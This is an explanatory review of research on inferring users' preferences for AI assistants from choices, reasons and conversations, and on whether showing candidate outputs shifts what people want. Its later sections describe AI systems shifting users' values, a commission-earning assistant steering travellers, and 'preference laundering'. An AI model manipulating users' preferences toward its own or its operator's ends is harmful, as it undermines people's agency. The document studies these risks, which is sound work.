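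A designer who mainly wants short emails will pick the short draft in the first pair. A designer who wants warmth or less deference will pick the long one, and the second pair, in which both drafts have 15 words, then shows which of those two the designer wants. If the designer wants both brevity and directness, the first pair shows only which matters more in that case. A comment such as "less grovelling, please" would settle the question faster than either pair.

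These choices don't show how widely the rule applies. It might apply only to emails to Ada, to all payment reminders, or to every work email. The designer might still want to sound deferential when asking a former professor for a reference, so the assistant should ask about a case like that before applying the rule to every work email.

### Inferring principles from choices alone

In constitutional AI, a training method introduced by Anthropic, a language model judges outputs by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start with pairs of outputs and people's choices between them, and look for a short list of principles that lets a model reproduce the choices:

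$$\arg\max_c\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that model $M$ makes when it follows the list $c$. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles. Their method searches for such a list in five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair and the person's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
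2. The program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records which output fits it better, or that the principle isn't relevant.
5. The program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs or don't help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the others by the number of choices they match minus the number they contradict, and keeps the top few.

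The ranking can give a broad, unreliable rule the same score as a narrow, reliable one. If "shorter" matched 14 of the designer's choices and contradicted 6, and "less deferential" matched 9 and contradicted 1, both would score 8.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a public set of human choices between model outputs, using 65 pairs to write the principles and another 65 to test them. The principles didn't improve GPT-4o's predictions, because it already shared most people's general preferences. So the researchers also reversed every choice, to see whether the method could learn preferences the model didn't share. GPT-4o matched the reversed choices 66% of the time with the principles and 27% when asked only to pick the best output. With 324 pairs to write the principles and another 324 to test them, it matched 61% and 34%.

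These are large gains, but a model that always gave the opposite of its usual answer would have scored 73% and 66%, so the principles lost some of the information in the choices. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance on the reversed choices when given the same principles, so even a correct rule may be useless if it goes against a model's usual behavior.

Without the last two steps, performance fell on every dataset, and on reversed choices the principles were no better than guessing. An assistant skips those steps when it saves the first plausible explanation of a user's choice as a rule.

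Findeis and colleagues also wrote three principles for each of two people who had compared chatbot answers on the website Chatbot Arena. Each person's principles helped GPT-4o predict that person's choices but worked poorly for the other person's. However, the two people had made only 9 and 12 choices, and the test reused the choices that had produced the principles. With so little data, some rule will usually fit by luck. If a model proposed 50 unrelated rules that each matched any given choice half the time, there would be a 63% chance that at least one matched eight or more of nine choices.

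A principle can also fit many choices without being the reason for them. When Findeis and colleagues looked for biases, they found that people on Chatbot Arena picked the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" in 57% of the pairs where the description applied. Few of them would have given that reason. The researchers note that their method finds principles that correlate with choices but can't show that people used them.

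### Different lists fit the same choices

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested how much such a list explains, using six language models and collections of choices from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

| Property | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Held-out PRISM choices reproduced from lists by two different models | 65.7% and 66.0%, with very different principles |
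| Stability | How often two models agreed on which output fit a principle better | 72%, compared with 81% for one model run twice |
| Completeness | How often a model reading the whole list agreed with a majority vote of the separate principles | 73% |
| Faithfulness | Held-out choices reproduced by a model reading the list | 64.5% on average |

The two PRISM lists seem to describe different people. The list from a DeepSeek model included showing understanding of the user's concern and staying in character, while the list from GPT-4o-mini included inviting further discussion and giving practical advice about cash flow. Neither list is a more trustworthy explanation of people's choices than the other.

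Even 64.5% may overstate how well the principles capture the choices, because guessing would score 50% and a model reading the list can fall back on its own taste when no principle quite fits. The majority vote, which has no such fallback, reproduced 60.7% of the choices.

A list of principles is incomplete if it doesn't cover conflicts between them. For example, "be warm" is a reason to mention Ada's new office, while "keep it short" is a reason to leave it out. To reduce such problems, Clifford and colleagues had models rewrite weak principles after seeing examples where the principles succeeded and failed. Many of the revised principles included exceptions, such as giving specifics unless the user asked for brevity. The majority vote then reproduced 64.6% of choices, nearly as many as a model reading the list (65.5%), and the two methods agreed 78% of the time.

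The rewriting barely changed how often different models agreed on what a principle meant, so a developer who switches an assistant to a new model should recheck users' saved rules, even if the wording stays the same.

### Adding people's reasons

The simplest way to find out why someone chose an output is to ask. In an example from *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two chatbot replies ask what this means. A paid rater prefers the longer reply and explains in writing that the other seemed snarky and dismissive. A model given only the choice might infer instead that the rater likes detail.

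Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from such written reasons:

1. A language model rewrites each reason as one or more general principles.
2. The program groups similar principles.
3. A model summarises the five most central principles in each group.
4. The program scores each summary by how well it predicts people's choices, and keeps the best ones.

The method then adds principles from the PRISM survey, in which people described how AI should behave in general. The reasons people give for particular choices tend to omit problems that rarely come up or that models already avoid. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the reasons and 11.5% of the survey answers. Because the survey answers don't refer to particular outputs, the program can't score these principles against people's choices. Instead, it favours groups of statements with similar meanings, as a rough sign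 of consensus.

Bell and colleagues showed 51 people a list of ten principles made this way, five from each source, and a list of ten inferred from choices alone. Forty-one preferred the first list for personal use. Another 50 people rated principles from both lists one at a time and showed no significant preference for either set, but they rated the principles inferred from choices alone higher on fairness.

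The comparison doesn't show that the reasons helped, because the new list also contained general principles. Whenever participants said they had chosen a list because they valued safety, ethics or fairness, they had chosen the new one. To isolate the effect of reasons, the researchers would have needed a list based on choices and reasons but not the survey. They also asked people which list they liked, not whether it predicted their choices. Both lists summarised what many people wanted, so the study provides little evidence about writing rules for one user.

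After a user makes a choice, an assistant can ask why and treat the answer as a candidate rule. It should test the rule on other choices, because people's explanations can be wrong.

### Putting a fitted model into sentences

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, fit a statistical model to a person's choices and then express its estimates in sentences that the person can edit. Like OPEN, the model gives each feature a weight, but the features come from reasons that a language model writes about pairs of options. For films, the procedure is:

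1. The program selects pairs of films, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes reasons to choose each film.
3. It condenses the reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and action, and describes both ends of each.
4. It compares films on each dimension, and the program turns the comparisons into scores.
5. The program learns to estimate these scores from a numerical representation of a film's description, so it can also score new films.

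After each choice, the system shows the user up to three inferences, such as that they like highly emotional films. In one version, the user can keep or remove each inference. In another, they can change its level on a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The system then finds the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\sum_t\log\sigma\big((2y_t-1)\,u_t\cdot\theta\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

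For choice $t$, $u_t$ is the difference between the two films on the ten dimensions, and $y_t$ is 1 if the user picked the first film and 0 if they picked the second. The first term is large when the weights make the user's choices unlikely. The second penalizes extreme weights. The third pulls the weights towards $\bar\theta$, the weights implied by the user's edits. $\mu$ sets how much the edits count.

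In two experiments, 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas and 449 each made 20 about films. The table shows how much each addition changed prediction accuracy on choices left out of the fit.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Using the ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Then letting users keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
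| Or letting users change the level of inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The −0.7 change is not statistically significant, but the others are. The edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. On moral dilemmas, the gains depended on giving the edits less weight than they had during the experiment. Wojtowicz and colleagues chose the better weights after the experiment and tested them on people whose data they had not used to make that choice.

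In both experiments, participants preferred the summaries that included their edits. The people who kept or removed inferences about films had this preference even though their edits did not improve accuracy. A user's approval of a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule predicts their choices.

Each sentence corresponds to a number in the model, so no language model has to decide how to combine them when they conflict, as it would with a free-standing list of principles. But the sentences can only express a preference for more or less of something, so a weight for emotional depth can't represent "sad films, but never on a weeknight". The user may also take "emotional depth" to mean something other than what the model scored the films on.

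### Writing rules from a conversation

CLIPR asks questions first and uses the user's reactions afterwards to correct its rules. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, designed it for assistants that choose from a list of possible actions, such as which drink to bring with a sandwich. It works in four steps:

1. A language model examines a small set of example requests, each with several possible actions. It looks for differences between the actions that the conversation hasn't covered, such as hot or cold drinks.
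2. It asks the user about one of them, and repeats these steps until it judges that it knows enough or runs out of questions.
3. It writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold".
4. It follows the rules, and the user accepts or corrects each decision. If recent accuracy is unusually low, the model may ask another question and propose new rules. CLIPR adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old rules on the decisions made since the last review.

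In the main tests, Claude Opus 4.6 played users with fixed preferences. The table shows how often each method chose the action the user wanted, averaged over four models.

| | Kitchen requests | Tidying a house | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| GATE (model reads the conversation itself) | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| Rules from labelled examples, no conversation | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
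| No information about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

Hyk and Saisubramanian conclude that turning a conversation into rules is better than leaving it as a transcript. That may be true, but their test doesn't show how much the written rules contributed, because CLIPR also revised its rules using feedback on its decisions. Measuring the rules' contribution would have required a version of GATE with the same feedback.

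Thirty people also tried the methods. On requests like those in the examples, CLIPR was right 84.0% of the time and GATE 69.5%. On less familiar requests, the difference was two points and not significant. The researchers used one fixed set of preferences throughout, so the results show more about whether CLIPR can recover preferences it is tested on than about whether it can uncover people's own.

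Many CLIPR rules worked about as well when a different model followed them. This seems to conflict with Clifford and colleagues' results, but a rule like "Always serve drinks cold" leaves much less room for interpretation than "use more professional language". The meaning of a more concrete rule should depend less on the model, though neither study tested this directly.

To test the check on new rules, Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user give deliberately misleading answers. CLIPR still adopted 8 of the 33 proposed revisions. The check improved accuracy by 2 to 11 points, so it reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. A bad rule can pass if none of the recent decisions reveals the problem.

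### When the user's standards change

CLIPR's check can also reject a good rule. Suppose the designer has approved 20 short payment reminders, then decides after a misunderstanding that reminders should list every unpaid item. A rule requiring this would contradict the 20 approvals, so CLIPR would discard it. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable, and they designed the updates to fix mistakes in the original interview.

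People's standards can change even within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's outputs. The model's task was to extract names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria, graded outputs as good or bad, and saw how well the resulting checks matched their grades.

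Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had wanted every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model failed at this, they wanted to require it only of most entities. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades.

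Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and found this useful. Another, who hadn't, said the study's tool should make everybody look at 20 examples first. An assistant could likewise let users react to several drafts before it proposes a rule.

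The earlier reactions are harder to handle, because a rule fitted to early and late reactions together may describe neither the old standard nor the new one. But the latest reactions aren't automatically better. The people who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised it was too strict, or they may have settled for what the model could do. With nine participants and no later session, the study can't show how common such changes are or how long they last.

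The later methods do little about criteria drift. The model in *From Weights to Words* gives a person's first choice as much weight as their twentieth, and in CLIPR, a conflict with earlier decisions counts in favor of keeping the old rule.

### Checking a rule with the user

These methods suggest a way to check a rule before the assistant relies on it, although none of the studies tested the whole procedure. The assistant shows the user the rule and how it applies to a new case, accepts corrections, and keeps a record of the user reaction that led to the rule.

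The assistant might propose a rule to the designer, such as "In payment reminders, ask directly and don't apologise." The rule should name the tasks it covers, because the designer may agree with it for reminders but object to it elsewhere.

People may approve rules that don't predict their choices, so the assistant should next write a reminder to another client, once with the rule and once without. The original pair can't test the rule, because the assistant wrote the rule to explain that pair. The two versions should differ only in directness and apologies, or the designer may react to something else. The model that will follow the rule should write both, because the word "directly" might lead another model to write something different. Participants in the EvalGen study were keen to see how their checks performed on outputs they hadn't graded, and most looked mainly at the outputs that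 failed.

The designer might reply that an apology is appropriate when the invoice itself went out late. The assistant then adds this exception and compares the revised rule with the designer's earlier reactions. If the rule contradicts one of them, the assistant can show the designer both and ask which still holds. Like CLIPR's check, this compares the rule with earlier reactions, but it doesn't assume that the older reaction is right.

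The assistant should save the rule with a record of where it came from:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | In payment reminders, ask directly and don't apologise |
| Exception | Apologise if the invoice went out late |
| Source | Chose draft B over draft A for invoice 212, and commented "less grovelling, please" |
| Check | Preferred the direct version of a reminder to another client |

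The record lets the assistant withdraw a rule when it learns that it misread the evidence for it. Suppose the assistant had also saved "Use first names with clients" because the designer chose draft B, which began with "Hi Ada". If the designer later mentions that Ada is an old friend, the assistant can trace the rule to that one choice and delete it. The rule about apologies would remain, because the designer's comment and the reminder to the other client also support it.

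## Checking whether the options changed what the person wants

A record of where a rule came from shows which drafts the user compared, but not what they would have wanted after comparing different drafts, or none. A preference shift is the difference between what a person wants after an elicitation and what they would have wanted without it. Nobody can observe both in the same person, so researchers have to estimate the shift by comparing groups.

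### Four explanations for one choice

Suppose the traveller asks for a cheap flight from Melbourne to Washington, looks at three itineraries and picks one with a night in Los Angeles. They then tell the assistant that they like to break up long flights. At least four things could explain this.

| What happened | The traveller's side of it | If the assistant had shown the options differently |
|---|---|---|
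| Recognised an existing preference | They sleep badly on planes and have stopped overnight before, but didn't think to say so | They would still have wanted an overnight stop |
| Learned a relevant fact | They wanted a proper night's sleep and found out that the fare includes a hotel | They would have wanted the stop once they heard about the hotel |
| Formed a new preference | They had never considered a stop, and liked the idea of an evening by the sea | They might have come to want something else |
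| Responded to an irrelevant feature | They picked the itinerary at the top of the list | They would have picked whatever was at the top |

The assistant gets the same choice and the same explanation in each case, so it can't use them to tell which case is true. The traveller may not know either, for the same reason that DITTO's participants couldn't say where their preferences had come from.

People can be completely unaware that an irrelevant feature affected their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1970s experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to judge four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and people cited differences that did not exist.

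More than one explanation can also apply at once. The traveller may have read about the hotel only because that itinerary was at the top. A study that measures only the total shift in preference would not separate the useful news about the hotel from the effect of the list order.

### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, showed that people's apparent preferences can depend on how they express them. People chose between two bets, one with a higher chance of winning and the other with a larger prize, and later put a price on each bet separately. Those who chose the bet with the higher chance of winning often put a higher price on the other bet. The three experiments involved 261 male undergraduates, some of whom played the bets for real while others received an hourly wage.

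Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about these two bets:

| | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result | His three bids | Times he chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) | 150 points (25 in 36) | 385 | 500, 650, 550 | 0 of 3 |
| Bet B | 400 points (35 in 36) | 100 points (1 in 36) | 386 | 400, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

The bets are worth almost the same on average. Every time, he chose B but bid more for A, so a single careless answer can't explain the conflict. When the interviewer asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

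Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward for the bet's other features, so the size of the prize dominates the price. People choosing between two bets have no such natural starting point. Their later study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average, so the effect isn't limited to students in a laboratory.

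A travel assistant may likewise get a different ranking if it asks what the traveller would pay for each itinerary than if it shows the itineraries side by side. Slovic later argued that people often construct preferences while answering, and Wu describes this as assembling them during elicitation rather than retrieving them from a stable mental store. On this view, there may be no fact about which bet the student really preferred.

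A study of preference shifts has to measure everyone's preferences in the same way, because people sometimes choose one bet but set a higher price on the other. If one group set prices and another made choices, the groups could differ even if the assistant had influenced nobody. Such a reversal doesn't by itself show that pricing a bet changes what someone chooses afterwards.

### GATE's check for a shift

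Li and colleagues checked whether using GATE had shifted people's preferences, because machine-learning systems can change people's behaviour in ways that make it easier to predict. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after using GATE with the share who said yes after only writing a prompt. The two shares were generally close, and the researchers concluded that preferences had not shifted.

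This is reasonable evidence that GATE didn't push everyone in the same direction. But the averages can match even when individuals change their answers. Suppose 50 out of 100 people, after writing a prompt, would accept an email address with a plus sign. GATE's questions might lead 15 of them to reject it and 15 of the other 50 to accept it. The share would still be 50%, even though 30 people had changed their minds.

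If the share of yes answers is $p_0$ without GATE and $p_1$ with it, the share of people whose answer changed, $c$, can be anywhere in this range:

$$|p_1-p_0|\;\le\; c\;\le\;\min(p_0+p_1,\;2-p_0-p_1)$$

Li and colleagues report that the answers to a test question had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about what you get when 77% of people answer one way and 23% the other. If both groups split 77 to 23, anywhere from zero to 46% of people could have changed their answer.

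GATE adapts its questions to the user, so it could plausibly shift different users' preferences in opposite directions. Someone who mentions running may get more questions about running and finish the session keener on it, while someone who mentions cooking may become keener on cooking. These changes could cancel out in the average.

The groups were also small, with 20 to 30 people for each method in each domain. If 25 people wrote prompts and 75 used GATE, the difference between their acceptance rates on a case that half of people accept would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. A shift that affected many cases in the same way would be easier to detect. The people who wrote prompts, who served as the comparison group, had also just spent up to five minutes describing what they wanted, which may have changed their views.

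Five minutes on these topics is a weak test anyway, because most adults already know whether they like reading about sport and have some opinion about stealing food. An assistant is more likely to shape someone's preferences when they know little about the options, as with the first-time buyer of hiking boots. GATE also showed people only questions and invented cases, not candidate outputs for a task of their own. The interview about Bluesky feeds may have made people harder to please, which gives some reason to expect shifts in other settings.

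### Defending an answer they had rejected

In Wu's own experiment, fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of real chatbot answers to other people's questions. After four of each person's choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. The answer they had chosen was no longer visible. Failing to notice such a switch is called choice blindness.

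Participants objected to 18 of the 200 switches (9%). In the original choice blindness experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of switches at the time. The explanations Wu's participants wrote suggest that they reacted in several ways.

| What the explanation said | Share of switches |
|---|---|
| This was not the answer they had selected | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had originally picked | 34.5% |
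| Reasons that fit the rejected answer on the screen | 21% |
| General praise that could fit either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Only a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the rejected answer. Over a third fit the original choice, so those participants may have kept their original preference without noticing the switch. Nine people never objected during the task but described the switching in a questionnaire afterwards. The headline figure of 91% undetected therefore doesn't measure how many people's preferences changed.

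The preferences were probably weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who has rejected an email that threatens their landlord would surely be more likely to notice if the assistant presented it as their choice. The confidence interval for the 91%, from 86% to 94%, is also too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 200 switches were independent, although all 18 objections came from 11 people.

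Wu didn't have participants choose again later, so the experiment can't show whether defending the rejected answer made them like it more. Wu cites earlier experiments in which similar switches did have later effects. False feedback about people's choices between faces affected their later choices, and secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions.

This tests how people react to candidate outputs, but the outputs are not for the participants' own tasks, and an honest assistant would not swap them on purpose. An assistant could still record a choice incorrectly. If a user picked draft B and the assistant then asked them to confirm "You chose draft A", the user might well agree and even give a reason.

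### Value priorities after a conversation

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a conversation with an AI changes what people consider important even when the AI recommends nothing. In their preregistered experiment, 200 adults in the United States each read three real dilemmas from people seeking advice, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, they wrote advice and completed a questionnaire about their values.

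The groups differed only in the second task. Three groups of 50 talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The models were instructed to act as thinking partners and not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. The control group read a fixed AI-written text about the considerations already in the dilemma.

The main measure was personal focus, the importance people gave to values such as achievement and independence relative to values that concern other people and society. Each questionnaire had 19 statements rated from 1 to 6. For a measured outcome $Y$, the shift in a conversation group $c$ is its change since the first task minus the control group's change:

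$$\tau_c=(Y_{c,2}-Y_{c,1})-(Y_{\text{control},2}-Y_{\text{control},1})$$

Suppose the conversation group moved from −0.4 to 0.1 while the control group moved from −0.4 to −0.3. The shift would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 points. Subtracting the control group's change removes the effects of answering the questionnaire twice and writing advice twice.

| Group | Shift towards personal focus, in points | In standard deviations |
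|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

All three shifts were statistically significant. At the start, every group leaned 0.3 to 0.5 points towards social values on average, so shifts of this size were roughly enough to cancel that lean. The shifts came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers success and status, and people didn't report caring much less about others.

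The shift was short-lived. When participants then advised on the third dilemma without any AI, the differences from the control group fell to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, none of them significant, within a session that typically lasted under half an hour. But a shift that lasts only a few minutes could still lead someone to buy a nonrefundable ticket. Rahman and colleagues point out that the values active during a judgment predict the choice a person makes at that moment especially well.

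The averages had returned to their earlier levels, so comparing only the averages would have missed a change in the spread within the groups. By the third task, people who had talked with an AI differed less in how strongly they favoured some values over others, though they had not become detectably more alike in which values they favoured. Relative to the control group, the variation in strength had shrunk by 39% of its original level.

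How intelligent, likeable or trustworthy participants found the AI did not significantly predict how much it shifted their values.

The study tested conversations about somebody else's problem, not candidate outputs. Its control group also read AI-written text, so the study can't show how people's priorities would have developed without any AI. People who had conversations also spent about four minutes longer on the second task, so part of the shift may come from the extra time spent thinking about the dilemma.

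Rahman and colleagues describe other experiments that more closely resemble showing people candidate outputs. People who wrote with a model that favoured one side of a debate leaned towards that side in both their text and the attitudes they reported afterwards. In another experiment they cite, five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change moral judgments had effects for two weeks, while neutral chats had none.

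### Changing the wording of the question

An assistant that asks which of two drafts is "more professional" may get a different answer from one that asks which the user would rather send. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied such effects in a simple game. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments and assumes a particular model of how people make them. The researchers tried to get people to conform to that model.

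In the game, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Participants compared short clips of two paths. Suppose the goal is eight moves away. One path goes three moves towards it and scores −3. The other goes three moves in the opposite direction but collects two coins and scores −1, so it is ahead when the clip ends. If both vehicles then head straight for the goal and find no more coins, the path with the coins finishes with 38 points and the direct path with 42. A participant could reasonably prefer either clip, depending on whether they judge the points collected so far or the quality of the decisions.

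Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" with other wordings, using nine people per group in the ordinary game and ten per group in a version with tunnels that lead to random places.

| Game | Wording | Intended emphasis | Result compared with the neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points collected in the clip | Significant shift as intended |
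| Ordinary | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Quality of the decisions | No significant shift |
| Tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Quality of the decisions | No significant shift |
| Tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Points collected and the position reached | No significant shift as intended, but one towards the quality of the decisions |

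Only one of the four intended shifts was significant, so the results are weak evidence that a developer can steer answers in a chosen direction by rewording a question. The unintended shift suggests that the effects of rewording are also hard to predict. With nine or ten people per group, a few unusual participants could have greatly affected any of these results.

Other methods had clearer effects. When the interface showed each path's score on one of the two standards, people's choices moved significantly towards that standard, in groups of about 40 people. Training people to apply a standard also worked in the game they trained on.

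None of this shows that participants came to want something different. Everyone learned the same scoring rules, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues were trying to change how people expressed their preferences, not their underlying goals. A person who says one path has better immediate outcomes may still prefer the other. An assistant could mistake the answer to a narrow question for a general preference. The clips are also only a rough stand-in for drafts or plans, and the study included no later measurement.

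### Early evidence from design fixation

Designers worry about a related effect called design fixation, in which an example limits the ideas that people consider. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) studied it in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*. Sixty people with some experience of visual design saw the same example of a chatbot's avatar, then had 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas for one as they could. A third worked without further help, a third could search Google Images, and a third could generate images with a 2023 version of Midjourney.

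The researchers counted how many of the example's 14 salient features appeared in each sketch. Their statistical model implies these figures for a typical sketch:

| Help available | Share of features | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 3.3 |
| Google Images | 33% | 4.6 |
| Midjourney | 35% | 4.9 |

Both tools were associated with more copying from the example. The difference between them was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so the effect may come more from looking at pictures in general than from AI. People with Midjourney also produced fewer and less varied sketches on average, although the evidence for this was weaker. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues report that some participants fixated on the generated images instead of the original example.

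The generated images were a kind of candidate output, but the study measured what people drew rather than what they wanted. Someone might copy the example's antenna because they couldn't think of anything better in 20 minutes, then happily choose an avatar without one. Kim and colleagues reported a more recent case of fixation, but their preliminary study had no comparison group.

### A trial that would answer the question

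Each of these studies lacks something needed to measure whether candidate outputs change what users want.

| Study | What people reacted to | Comparison group | Measured before? | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Questions and invented cases | Wrote a prompt alone | No | Straight afterwards |
| Wu | AI answers to other people's questions | None, but most choices were not switched | Yes, the original choice | Straight afterwards |
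| Rahman and colleagues | Conversation about someone else's dilemma | Read a fixed AI-written text | Yes | One task later |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Paths in a game | Answered a neutral question | No | During the task |
| Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues | An example and images for inspiration | Saw the example only | No | During the task |

A better trial could recruit people who are planning a long trip. At the start, each participant would choose between 20 pairs of itineraries that trade off price, total time and overnight stops. Some participants, picked at random, would receive credit towards an itinerary they had chosen, so that everyone had a reason to choose carefully. The researchers would then randomly assign people to four groups, each with ten minutes for the next part:

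- **Unaided:** participants think about their trip without an assistant.
- **Facts only:** participants read the facts that appear in the itineraries, such as which fares include a hotel, but see no itineraries.
- **Set A:** an assistant shows three itineraries, two of which have an overnight stop.
- **Set B:** an assistant shows three itineraries, two of which have short connections.

Both sets would contain the same facts. Within each set, the order would be random, and half of the participants would see "stopover" instead of "layover".

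Afterwards, everyone would choose between 20 new pairs with the same trade-offs as before but different cities and airlines. New pairs make it harder for people to repeat their earlier answers just to look consistent. Rahman and colleagues similarly split a 57-item questionnaire into three parts so that nobody answered the same item twice. Participants would also describe in their own words what they wanted, before and after.

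The four explanations for the traveller's choice predict different results.

| Explanation | What the trial would show |
|---|---|
| Recognising an existing preference | People who saw itineraries describe their wishes more fully, but choose much as the unaided group does |
| Learning a relevant fact | The facts-only group shifts as much as the groups that saw itineraries |
| Forming a new preference | Sets A and B lead to different choices, whatever the order and wording |
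| Responding to an irrelevant feature | Choices after the same set depend on the order or wording |

The average shift for each set is the change in its group minus the change in the unaided group, as in the formula for $\tau_c$. To detect individual changes that cancel out in the average, the researchers should also count how often each person switched between matching pairs. If the unaided group switched on 20% of pairs and the set A group on 30%, the itineraries probably changed some people's preferences, even if the share choosing overnight stops stayed the same. Seeing itineraries might also make people more consistent, which would reduce random switching and hide real changes. Including a few matching pairs within each session would show how much switching is random.

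The initial choices could influence people's final choices by making them think about overnight stops. The researchers could check this by having a random part of each group skip the initial choices.

The trial would need far more people than most of these studies had. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in how often two groups choose overnight stops. Suppose also that this share varies between people with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 25 points, and that the initial and final shares have a correlation $r$ of 0.6. The number needed in each group is then

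$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2(1-r^2)}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 7.84\times 0.0625\times 0.64}{0.0025}\approx 250$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect. That makes about 1,000 people in total, plus extra to allow for dropouts and for those who skip the initial choices. With 25 people per group, as in GATE, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points.

Two weeks later, participants would make another 20 choices without being reminded of the itineraries. If the groups no longer differed, the itineraries had only a temporary effect, like the conversations about values, although that effect could still have influenced a purchase made on the day people saw them. If the difference remained, the researchers could show each group the set it had missed and have everyone choose once more. If the groups then agreed, the lasting difference probably came from each group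 not having seen the other's options. If they still disagreed, seeing the other set had not undone the effect of the first.

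## Deciding which influence is acceptable and limiting the rest

Measuring a preference shift doesn't show whether it was bad. One traveller may come to like overnight stops because the assistant mentioned a free hotel, and another because the assistant, which earns a commission on hotels, showed no other options. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. People disagree about where to draw these lines.

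### Whether an assistant should help people form preferences

Saracay and colleagues argue that an assistant should teach people about the choice they are making, because questions alone don't help a first-time boot buyer who has never heard of lug depth. They connect this to the wider AI safety problem of how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. If an assistant recommends five pairs of boots to a buyer who has learned nothing, the buyer has to trust its ranking. Knowing what to look for would give the buyer grounds to disagree.

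Kanwal and Tran (2026) make the main argument for caution in *Constructive Alignment*. If we judge a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we can't tell whether it respects their agency or gets the result it favours by changing what they want. The traveller whose assistant earns a commission may be just as pleased with the hotel as the traveller whose assistant doesn't. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for this kind of influence when it happens over many interactions and the system's own objectives become part of what the user wants.

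Some users share this concern. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence people. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others suspected bias from designers, companies or governments. They might not object to an assistant explaining lug depth, since it can do so without favouring a particular boot.

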